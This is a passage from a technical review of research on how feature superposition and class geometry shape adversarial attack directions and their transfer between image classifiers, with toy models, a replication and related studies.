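| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −1.12 |

The perturbation changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 the most. Both are bystanders, and together they account for 72% of its squared length. Adding evidence for class 3 pushes h away from class 1 and slightly towards class 2, so it helps the attack more than adding the same amount of evidence for class 2. Class 4 is equally far from classes 1 and 2, and its evidence stays the same.

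Now suppose that only class 1 is active, with value a. Class 1 leads class 2 by 0.69a, and g has length 1.86, so the attack reaches the boundary at a length of 0.37a. The evidence for the five classes is then 0.86a, 0.14a, 0.22a, 0 and −0.22a. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but the slightest further step changes the network's output to class 2.

Evidence in the argmax task cannot be negative, so a real attacker has to leave class 5 at zero. The best perturbation under this constraint reaches the boundary at 0.47a.

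If the network had five dimensions and orthogonal class directions, g would be (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The attack would lower class 1 and raise class 2 until both equaled a/2, which would take a length of 0.71a. Beyond that point, class 2 would have the most evidence, so the network's new answer would be correct. Superposition roughly halves the length needed and, more importantly, lets the network's answer change while the correct class stays the same.

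### Two networks of equal rank with different attacks

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and a bottleneck of width m limits the decoder's rank to m. Earlier researchers had linked low-rank weights to adversarial vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues use two small examples to show that rank doesn't determine the attack. Both examples have three classes in two dimensions, with the first class at (1, 0) and the second at (0, 1), and they differ only in the position of the third class.

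| | Direction of class 3 | Changes to inputs 1, 2 and 3 when attacking from class 1 to class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.71, 0.71) | −1, 1, 0 |
| Model B | (0.71, −0.71) | −1, 1, −1.41 |

In model A, class 3 lies midway between the other two, so its input doesn't change, but in model B its input changes the most. The two models have the same rank, width and latent plane, so the subspace in which attacks can act is not enough to distinguish them.

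Model A also illustrates the paper's caveat that the formula considers one pair of classes at a time. If an input starts with evidence of 1 for class 1 and an attack follows the formula towards class 2, the evidence for the three classes at one point is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The logits are then 0.70, 0.30 and 0.71, so the network predicts class 3, for which there is no evidence, while the logit for class 2 is still well below the other two. When a third class lies between the original and the target, the best targeted attack may depend on more than one boundary.

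### How closely PGD follows the formula

To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size from different random starting weights. They ran untargeted ℓ2 PGD attacks with a budget of 0.2 and compared each successful perturbation with the formula's direction. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

An independent team retrained the small classifiers in 2026, repeated the test, and found even closer agreement than the original had. They also added a more demanding comparison, with random directions that happened to succeed as attacks. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, which documents the image classifiers from the same replication effort, cautions that where the replication and the original differ, neither is automatically wrong.

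| Classes (k) | Width (m) | PGD, original | PGD, replication | Random directions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators think their scores are higher because they let PGD keep improving the perturbation, whereas the original attack stops as soon as the answer changes. The gradient that PGD follows supports this. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at an input of class s is

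∇L = Σ p_c W_eᵀ(w_c − w_s)

where the sum runs over every other class c, and p_c is the probability that the network gives to that class. Each PGD step therefore mixes the formula's directions for all the wrong classes, weighted by how probable the network considers them. In the five-class example, classes 2 and 5 are equally probable at the start, and the first gradient has a cosine of only 0.59 with the formula's direction for either. As the input nears one boundary, the class on the other side outweighs the rest and the mixture approaches a single formula. Stopping early leaves more of the initial mixture in the perturbation, and with 90 classes there are more directions to mix.

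Stevinson and colleagues also tried a nonlinear network, in which the decoder has biases and a ReLU. The cosines were again 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90. They left out the six-class network because some of its outputs got stuck at zero during training. This is only a mild test of nonlinearity, because when the logits of both classes are above zero, the gradient of their margin is the same as in the linear network.

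### Attacks that do not compute the gradient

PGD computes gradients, so its agreement with the formula might reflect the choice of attack. Stevinson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at a budget of 0.1 with two attacks that only query the network's outputs. At this budget, PGD scored 0.95 for 30 classes and 0.97 for 90.

The first attack, SPSA, scored 0.86 and 0.79. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the attack as follows.

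1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Evaluate the loss a small step along v and a small step the opposite way.
3. Divide the difference by the distance between the two points and multiply by v.
4. Average the results over many random vectors, take a step along the average, and pull the result back within the budget.

If the function is linear over the small step, the average converges to the gradient, so SPSA gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. With 100 random vectors, a single estimate would typically have a cosine of 0.88 with the true gradient for 30 inputs and 0.73 for 90. Sampling noise could therefore explain why SPSA scored lower than PGD and did worse on the larger network.

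*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second attack, which was designed for images and doesn't estimate a gradient. It alters a randomly placed square patch, keeps the change only if the margin of the correct class shrinks, and stops at the first success. On the network with 90 classes, its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the direction the formula predicts.

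The value of 0.55 is well below PGD's, as expected from an attack that stops once any perturbation works. The square patches also suit networks that process images in small neighbouring regions, and a list of evidence for 90 classes has no such layout. But 0.55 is well above the 0.21 that the replicators found for successful random directions on a network of the same size, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

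These results show that the agreement doesn't depend on PGD, but they still depend on the gradient. In a linear network, a change shrinks the margin only if it points partly along the margin's gradient, so an attack that keeps such changes gradually builds up a perturbation in that direction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends gradient-free attacks mainly for detecting networks whose gradients are misleading. The argmax network is linear and its margin gradient is exact, so such a test had little to detect.

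### The formula is the gradient of the margin

In a plain-language summary of the work, Stevinson and colleagues say that in simple models they can predict in advance which attacks will succeed. The main objection is that, as far as the direction is concerned, the prediction contains nothing that the gradient doesn't. The margin of this network is

z_t − z_s = (w_t − w_s) · W_e x

and its gradient with respect to x is W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), which is the formula. An attacker who had never heard of superposition would compute the same vector.

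The result for linear classifiers is also older. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation between two classes of any linear classifier points along the difference between their weights. To choose the target, it divides each class's margin by the length of the corresponding weight difference and takes the class with the smallest result. If we multiply the encoder and decoder together, the argmax network is a linear classifier with weights W_eᵀw_c for class c.

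PGD follows gradients, so on a linear network its attack should be close to the one the formula gives, whether or not superposition matters. A low score would have suggested that the attack had not converged, that a third class had affected it, or that inputs were at the edge of their range. It would not have been evidence against the idea that interference makes networks vulnerable.

The replicators ran a targeted attack for every ordered pair of classes, and the cosine with the formula was above 0.96 for both successful and failed attacks. It was just as high in networks with as many dimensions as classes, where the attacks could not produce an adversarial example. Those networks have no superposition, so a high cosine can't be evidence that superposition causes the attack.

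Random directions are also too weak a baseline. Any successful attack on a linear network must have a positive cosine with the formula for the class it reaches. With six classes, the replicators' successful random directions score 0.64, which shows how much of an attack's score can come from success alone. This score falls as the number of inputs grows, consistent with Fawzi and colleagues' result on random perturbations. Random directions succeed mostly on examples that were already close to a boundary. An attack with a cosine of 0.21 succeeds only if the distance to the boundary is at most about a fifth of the attack budget.

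The formula predicts the attack's direction before the input is seen, but so does the gradient of the margin computed at any other input, because a linear network has the same margin gradient everywhere. The prediction also requires knowing which class the attack will reach, and for untargeted attacks the replicators took that class from the attack's outcome.

The formula adds an explanation of the gradient's entries, which could otherwise reflect either interference or real evidence. The argmax task is constructed so that evidence for class 3 never affects whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger sum. So the changes of 1.12 and −1.12 in the five-class example can come only from the overlap between directions.

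### Removing superposition

The objection applies to the attack's direction but not to whether the attack fools the network. When Stevinson and colleagues set m equal to k, the networks learned orthogonal class directions, and no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at each budget they tried. The formula explains why, because orthogonal directions of equal length make the logits proportional to the sums of evidence, so the network's answer changes exactly when the correct class does.

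They then kept the width fixed and increased the number of classes. The table gives robust accuracy for a budget of 0.2, with the replication's figures alongside.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
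| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy in the first row is only 92.0% at width 5, even though no attack succeeds when m equals k. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer, whereas robust accuracy also falls when the network was wrong before the attack. The researchers say only that their networks exceed 95% accuracy, so ordinary errors could account for much of the gap between 92.0% and 100%.

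Imperfect training is a more likely explanation than scoring against the original class. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and their figures for the first row are higher at both widths. If they had scored the answers against the original class, a perturbation that really changed the correct class would have counted as a failure. A budget of 0.2 can close a gap of 0.28 between two classes, so about 28% of the inputs with a single piece of evidence would have failed, far more than the 1.3% and 8% in the table.

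The replicators also used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes these settings, but the replicators found them missing from the released code. They attribute their lower figures at width 5 to the stronger attack, and their higher figures at width 2 to longer training. The released code gave 95.0%, 97.0%, 66.4% and 36.7% at width 5, so its figures began to decline only after two classes per dimension.

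Both teams nevertheless found a large fall in robust accuracy as superposition increased. The number of classes changes along with the amount of superposition, and adding classes also adds inputs and possible wrong answers. But extra classes are harmless without superposition, because a network with orthogonal directions of equal length computes the sums correctly for any number of classes.

A rough calculation for width 2 shows how much of the fall the geometry can explain. It assumes that the class directions are evenly spaced, each class has one input, only one class is active with a random value a between 0 and 1, and no input can go below zero. With four, six and eight classes, the shortest attack that fools the network has length 0.58a, 0.38a and 0.26a, so a budget of 0.2 fails on 65%, 47% and 23% of inputs. The replicators measured 79.5%, 50.4% and 18.7%.

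Stevinson and colleagues also conclude from the table that a wider bottleneck makes a network more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. The evidence for this is weaker. Their own figures support it in three of the four rows. In the replication, the wider network was clearly more robust only at four classes per dimension, and it was less robust at one and two.

### Changing one class and comparing pairs

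In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to remain orthogonal to all the others during training. As the formula predicts, attacks between two other classes did not change the orthogonal class's input, since its overlap with both readout directions is zero.

This result follows from the algebra when the overlaps are zero, but the constraint determined this part of the attack before there was a trained network whose gradient could be computed. This is a small example of deliberately changing the geometry and predicting how the attack will change.

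The replicators' comparison of individual pairs of classes also bears on the role of geometry. In networks with superposition, attacks succeeded more often between classes whose directions interfered more strongly. A short calculation shows why. Let c be the cosine between the directions of two classes, and suppose that all directions have length 1 and are spread evenly through the latent space. If only the first class is active, with value a, and inputs may take any value, the distance to the boundary with the second is

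a · √( m(1 − c) / (2k) )

In the five-class example, the distance is 0.37a to the boundary with a neighbouring class and 0.60a to the boundary with a class two places away. The distance shrinks when more classes share each dimension and when the two classes' directions lie closer together. The Gram matrix therefore shows, before any input is chosen, which mistakes an attacker can cause most easily.

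The result supports interference as the explanation for the differences between pairs. It doesn't give an attacker new information, because someone with the trained network could rank the pairs equally well from its margin gradients and logits.

To predict the full attack direction before training, a researcher must know how the network will arrange its classes. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged the classes differently depending on their starting weights, although correlations in the data made the arrangements more alike. For uncorrelated data, the researcher has to read the angles from the trained weights, and by then the gradient is also available.

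## Why an attack on one network works on another

When an attacker computes a perturbation on network A and applies it to network B, the attack doesn't use B's gradient. Transfer is therefore a stricter test of feature geometry than agreement with PGD, which follows the gradient of the network under attack. The attacker still needs A's gradient, or the equivalent formula, so geometry has to add an explanation of which pairs of networks share attacks.

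### Networks that differ by a rotation

Suppose B is a copy of A with its latent space rotated. A rotation or reflection multiplies every vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I, and it keeps all lengths and angles. B's encoder is then QW_e, and its readout direction for class c is Qw_c. The best perturbation on B from class s to class t points along

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

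which is also the best direction on A. Stevinson and colleagues use this proof to connect geometry with transfer.

The rotation also cancels in the logits, so A and B give the same output for every input, and any attack on one works on the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for any invertible linear map of the latent space if the readout directions change to compensate. Such a map can stretch the space and change the angles between features, so two networks can share every input attack even when their feature geometry differs.

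In the small argmax classifiers, the readout directions align with the input directions. With one input per class, the table of overlaps between classes is therefore also the table of logits that each input produces. If two of these networks have similar geometry, they compute similar functions, so attacks transfer between them almost automatically.

The five-class example shows how much the order of the classes matters. In both networks, the classes lie 72° apart around a circle, but the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in network A and 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 in network B. The networks have the same width, rank and set of angles, but classes that are neighbours in A are two places apart in B. The table gives the best attack from class 1 to class 2 on each network.

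| Class | Change to the input, network A | Change to the input, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.81 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.12 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 1.12 |

The two attacks are perpendicular. If inputs can take any value, A's attack does not move B's activation vector, however large the perturbation, because its effects on B cancel.

### Directions that the data impose

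Networks can also share an attack direction because they learned the same task, whatever their latent spaces look like. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved this for linear classifiers and some networks with one hidden layer. They call a direction adversarial if moving far enough along it changes the classifier's answer, with no limit on the distance.

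Take a training set that a linear classifier can separate, with labels y of +1 and −1. The maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest points, has weights w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Let w and b be the weights and constant of any other linear classifier that gets every training point right. Then

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0

because yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive for every training point. A step against w* therefore lowers the score of a positive point on every such classifier, and a long enough step changes its label. The proof assumes nothing about how anyone trained the classifiers. Charles and colleagues extend it to pairs of linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source.

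For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights, the proof uses the fact that the region the network labels negative is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The direction from a negative training example to a positive one therefore leads out of the region from any starting point inside it, for every such network that classifies the training set correctly. This direction also works on linear classifiers, because their regions are convex too. The direction w* does not always work on the ReLU networks.

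Experiments on handwritten digits showed a similar asymmetry. Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Attacks computed on the neural networks transferred to other networks and, less strongly, to the linear classifiers. Attacks computed on the linear classifiers fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

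The theorems do not limit the length of the step, and a long enough step from a 3 towards an 8 produces a real 8. Even so, they show that some transfer can be explained without feature geometry.

### Three kinds of training data

To test whether shared geometry explains why attacks transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten argmax classifiers on each of three kinds of data, which gave 45 pairs of networks per kind.

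- In the uncorrelated data, each input is active or absent independently of the others.
- In the paired data, each input of one class has a partner in another class, and the two are active together.
- In the globally correlated data, each sample has a random phase φ, and an input of class c is active with probability p + A cos(φ + 2πc/k). Classes with neighbouring numbers are therefore often active together.

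They computed the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlated the two networks' cosines. Rotating a network does not change this correlation. The two five-class networks above would have a correlation of −1, although their attacks are perpendicular rather than opposite.

| Training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 | 90 classes in 30 | Attacks that transfer |
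|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

The transfer rates have standard deviations of 5, 18 and 11 points. The 45 pairs share only ten networks, so significance tests that treat the pairs as independent overstate the certainty. But the gap between 5% and 98% is far too large for this overlap to explain.

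### Other ways for correlation to raise transfer

Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the data restrict how a network can arrange its features, that this arrangement determines the interference between features, and that the interference determines the best attack. If so, networks trained on the same correlated data would be vulnerable to the same attacks because they arrange their features in the same way.

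However, the experiment changes only the data, and correlated data could also raise transfer by shrinking the margins between classes. A globally correlated input often contains evidence for several neighbouring classes, so a network may score the correct class only slightly above its neighbours, and even a poorly aimed perturbation can close that gap. If Stevinson and colleagues tested each group of networks on its own kind of data, these smaller margins could explain some of the rise in transfer.

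Testing all the networks on the same inputs would remove this difference. The paired networks can also be used as a check because their transfer rates vary widely. Pairs with more similar geometry should share more attacks, even though the kind of data is the same. An experimenter could also set the weights by hand to give two networks the orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, then attack both on identical inputs.

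The link from data to geometry is the more informative part of the chain, because in these classifiers similar geometry nearly guarantees transfer. It also bears on whether anyone can predict an attack before training. If inputs are independent once the phase is fixed, the covariance between the activity of classes i and j in the global data is

(A²/2) cos(2π(i − j)/k)

This is proportional to the cosine between two of k directions spaced evenly around a circle in numerical order. Someone who knew only the data could guess that the network will use this circle and write down the attack from the formula before the network exists. But the guess is right only if the network places classes that occur together close together. If it keeps them apart, it could order the classes as network B does, and the predicted attack would be perpendicular to the real one.

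### Whether correlated features separate or merge

Stevinson and colleagues hypothesise that a network arranges its features to minimise interference between those that are often active together, and they report that paired features become orthogonal.

The team that repeated the argmax experiments also found that both geometric similarity and transfer rise with correlation. Their figures for the paired and global data differ from the original ones, and they attribute this to different parameter settings. But they found that correlated classes tilted towards each other, the opposite of the original arrangement.

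The next experiment varied the width of the bottleneck and the probability that an input's partner is active when the input is. In a narrow bottleneck, partners moved closer together as this probability rose, until the pairs had merged onto roughly three shared directions. In a bottleneck with spare dimensions, partners stayed nearly orthogonal.

The original similarity scores are also hard to explain by orthogonality alone. With 90 classes, only 45 of the 4,005 pairs are partners. The average cosine between evenly spread directions is already close to zero, so fixing 45 cosines at exactly zero would hardly change the score. If the rise from 0.17 to 0.25 comes from the partners, a rough calculation puts their cosines at about 0.4 or 0.5 in magnitude. The calculation doesn't determine their sign, but the replicators observed positive cosines.

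*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains why merging can be useful. All four people who wrote the attack paper also worked on this one. It studies autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues. If "December" usually appears in the same text as "Christmas", a positive overlap between them adds correct evidence for "Christmas". When "Christmas" is absent, a negative bias can remove the weak false signal.

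This shared arrangement also needs smaller weights. If the data vary along only m directions, an autoencoder can reconstruct d features with squared weights that sum to m, whereas giving every feature a direction of length 1 requires squared weights that sum to d. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement, as does a narrow bottleneck.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the autoencoder placed the features around a circle in the order of the cycle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction.

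They also trained autoencoders on which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. The twelve months formed a circle in the learned directions, much as they did in the data's leading directions of variation. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the network's reconstruction of that word. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that correlated features sometimes merge.

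These results suggest that bottleneck width explains much of the disagreement. The task matters too. An autoencoder loses little by merging two features with similar values, but an argmax classifier has to pick whichever of two classes has more evidence, and it can't do that if they share a direction and so get the same logit. The replicators' narrow classifiers presumably merged the classes within each pair to keep the pairs apart.

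Merging also explains transfer better than orthogonality does. Three merged pairs spaced 120° apart have only one arrangement, up to rotation and reflection, so the best attacks from one pair to another would be the same in separately trained networks. With orthogonal partners, each pair can still lie at any angle to the others.

### A pretrained network with no fixed order

Image classifiers trained from scratch tend to arrange their classes in similar ways, but Stevinson and colleagues report an exception in their appendix. They took a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on more than 14 million images, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added a bottleneck. Accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were about equally spaced, but their order varied with the random starting weights.

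They attribute the arrangement to which classes a network confuses. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 confuse the same pairs of classes, so they place those classes in similar positions. A network that makes almost no mistakes has no such pattern. If so, the correlations that matter in image classifiers are those in the network's representations just before the last layer, which are harder to know before training than correlations in the input.

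The exception limits the geometric account, since more accurate networks might share less of their geometry. It also suggests testing whether attacks transfer well between these fine-tuned networks. If they do, the order of the classes in the bottleneck cannot be the reason, and the pretrained layers the networks share would be a more likely reason. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining is strongly associated with transfer between deepfake detectors, though it did not measure their gradients or representations.

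### Similarity and transfer in larger vision models

Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared 20 image networks in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks agree on which pairs of images are similar. Scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. Similarity did not correlate consistently with transfer across the networks for any of the 14 attacks tested.

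A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network did predict transfer for two groups of attacks. But success rates for these attacks had a standard deviation of only about three points, so always guessing the average would also have come close. Because similarity scores and success rates both varied so little, the test is weak evidence either way. A low correlation also does not refute the geometric account, because CKA compares how networks arrange images rather than the angles between feature directions.

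Nevertheless, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes using CKA to choose a varied set of networks for security tests, because measuring how much the attack directions of two networks overlap is currently infeasible.

Adversarial training has a clearer effect. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures on ImageNet photographs and tested transfer among some of them. Attacks computed on adversarially trained networks reduced the accuracy of other adversarially trained networks to 13.16%, while attacks computed on ordinary networks left it at 48.09%. When both networks were ordinary, attacks left accuracy at 32.88%. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to shared robust features.

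Their perturbation budget was 16/255 per pixel. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that untargeted attacks of this size may succeed by damaging the image, even if the networks share no attack direction. They recommend a budget of 4/255 or attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. They also mapped which pixels each network is sensitive to. The maps had almost nothing in common among ordinary classifiers but agreed to some extent among adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained networks. Because the maps measure sensitivity in input space, they show that the networks share weaknesses but not whether feature angles cause them.

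More similar input gradients do not guarantee that attacks transfer more often. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models based on the wiring of the fly's visual system with six convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The average cosine between input gradients was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 among convolutional networks of the same size. With the smallest perturbation that fooled the source network, attacks transferred 15% of the time among the fly models and 29% among the convolutional networks. With a larger, fixed perturbation budget, the fly models had the higher rate, at 61% compared with 50%. The study included only two convolutional networks of each size, so their averages are uncertain.

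Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations to the images transferred well between networks, but perturbations to the activations of an inner layer mostly did not. A rotation between the networks' latent spaces would produce this result. If B's latent space is a random rotation of A's, the best latent perturbations for the two networks typically have a cosine of only 1/√m, where m is the width of the layer. With 512 dimensions, that is about 0.04, even though the two networks have identical feature angles.

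Two networks may therefore have the same geometry even if latent attacks do not transfer between them. To test this, a researcher could estimate the rotation that best aligns the two latent spaces on ordinary images, apply it to the perturbation, and try the attack again. Gupta and colleagues found that latent attacks transfer between models that process both images and text when their latent spaces are already closely aligned.

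## The prediction tested on image classifiers

In an image classifier, many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the class scores, so feature geometry alone gives no formula for the attack on the pixels. But the weights of the last layer give the readout direction of each class, and Stevinson and colleagues used these directions to make a more limited prediction. An attack that moves an image from one class to another also changes the scores of all the other classes, and the readout directions should predict which of those scores rise and which fall.

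### A narrow layer before the class scores

The main network was a 12-layer vision transformer that represents each image as 384 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues added a linear bottleneck at the end, in which one matrix compresses the 384 numbers to m and a second turns these into k logits. They trained the whole network from scratch five times for each bottleneck width, with different random starting weights.

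For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the widths were 2, 3, 5 and 10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of the same kind of photograph, they were 20, 30, 50 and 100. In both series, the narrowest network had five classes per dimension and the widest had one.

The networks spread their class directions out. At width 2, the average overlap between two of the ten classes (the absolute cosine between their directions) was 0.61, the value that even spacing around a circle would give. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) describes the same pattern in a small network that represented each image of a handwritten digit, from ten classes, with two numbers.

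In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) found that networks put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together than dissimilar ones, such as cats and trucks. Forcing the classes into different places made the networks worse. This helps explain why the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes in similar ways whatever the starting weights. Their pretrained transformer was an exception.

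### Two profiles of the same attack

Suppose an attack moves an image from class s, the source, to class t, the target. The latent profile r has one entry for each class c:

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

If the attack moved the activation vector h straight along the difference between the two readout directions, the logit of class c would change in proportion to r_c. Computing r requires only the last layer's weights and the names of the two classes.

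The input profile a describes the perturbation δ that PGD actually found:

a_c = g_c · δ

Here g_c is the gradient of class c's logit with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation, a_c is approximately the change in that logit.

When ten classes are evenly spaced on a circle and the target is next to the source, r has an entry of 0.19 for the target and −0.19 for the source. The entry for the class two places beyond the target is 0.62, more than three times the target's. The attack should therefore raise this bystander class's score much more than the target's, as in the small argmax classifier with five classes.

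Stevinson and colleagues excluded the source and target and correlated the two profiles over the remaining classes. Any successful attack raises the target's logit relative to the source's, so including these two classes would guarantee some agreement, possibly a lot. For example, if ten classes are equally far apart, r is 1.11 for the target, −1.11 for the source and 0 for the other eight. If an attack then changes the target by 1, the source by −1 and the other eight by random amounts of about 0.3, the correlation over all ten classes is about 0.86, even though r predicts nothing about those eight.

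Another reason correlation is a sensible score here is that it is unaffected by any amount that is the same for every class, such as a function added to every logit or a vector added to every readout direction.

### How closely the profiles match

The table gives the average correlation for the vision transformers at three attack budgets per pixel.

| Classes and width | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
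|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, width 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 classes, width 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 10 classes, width 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 10 classes, width 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 classes, width 20 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 100 classes, width 30 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 100 classes, width 50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 100 classes, width 100 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

At every budget, the correlation rises as the bottleneck narrows. Stevinson and colleagues report the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on STL-10. They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10 because its 5,000 labelled images are too few to train the transformer from scratch.

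They also repeated the CIFAR experiments with a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across image patches and within them. These are the results for CIFAR-10.

| Width | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 correlation | MLP-Mixer accuracy | MLP-Mixer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 0.80 | 82.7% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 96.6% | 0.69 | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 96.3% | 0.46 | 90.9% | 0.33 |
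| 10 | 97.2% | 0.33 | 91.5% | 0.15 |

In the ResNet-50, the correlation rose without a large drop in accuracy. The transformer's higher correlation might have come from making more mistakes, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% at width 10 to 57.6% at width 2. The ResNet-50 lost less than three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its correlation still more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83% at all four widths while the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.38.

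### What the lower layers contribute

The readout directions describe only the last step of the computation. Everything between the pixels and the bottleneck enters through the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives that records how fast each of the m latent numbers changes with each pixel value. A small perturbation δ moves h by about Jδ. The gradient of class c's logit is Jᵀw_c, so

a_c = (Jᵀw_c) · δ = w_c · Jδ

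The input profile therefore depends on the pixels only through the latent shift Jδ. At width 2, that shift is two numbers, so even a perfect correlation between r and a would not show which pixels the attack changes.

To see what a match between the profiles requires, suppose the attacker takes one ℓ2 step along the gradient of the margin between s and t, so that δ is proportional to Jᵀ(w_t − w_s). If W is the matrix whose rows are the readout directions, then

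a ∝ W J Jᵀ (w_t − w_s)

r = W (w_t − w_s)

The two profiles differ only by the factor JJᵀ, an m × m matrix. If JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, changing the pixels moves h equally easily in every latent direction, and the two profiles match perfectly. The linear argmax classifier, where the encoder W_e replaces J, has this property when its input directions are evenly spaced. If some latent directions are easier to reach than others, the attack turns towards the easier ones.

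For a bottleneck of width 2, if a pixel change of fixed size can move h twice as far in its easiest direction as in its hardest, the cosine between the actual latent shift and w_t − w_s is at least 0.8 for any pair of classes. This minimum falls to 0.6 if the ratio is 3, and to 0.2 if it is 10. The cosine can't be negative, because the inner product of the two vectors is the squared length of Jᵀ(w_t − w_s).

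The actual attacks had ℓ∞ budgets, but this makes little difference to the argument. With thousands of pixels and roughly normally distributed gradient entries, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps move h in almost the same direction.

A high correlation thus partly reflects lower layers that distort latent directions only mildly, but the lower layers of deep networks can distort them more. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations from the directions that a network's hidden layers amplify most. Perturbations built using only 64 images fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 photographs, so the lower layers alone can determine a useful attack direction.

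The Jacobian also changes along the path of a large perturbation. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that larger perturbations aligned less well with the input direction that a network amplifies most, and attributed this to the growing departure from linearity. The same departure could explain why the correlation between r and a falls at larger budgets in the narrow networks, but it doesn't explain why the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.30 at width 10.

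### What an imprecise attack would score

Stevinson and colleagues compared the agreement between separately trained networks with the agreement expected from random weights, but gave no such baseline for the correlation between r and a. That baseline should be above zero, because a successful attack has to move h at least partly towards the target, and in a narrow bottleneck this requirement alone produces a high correlation.

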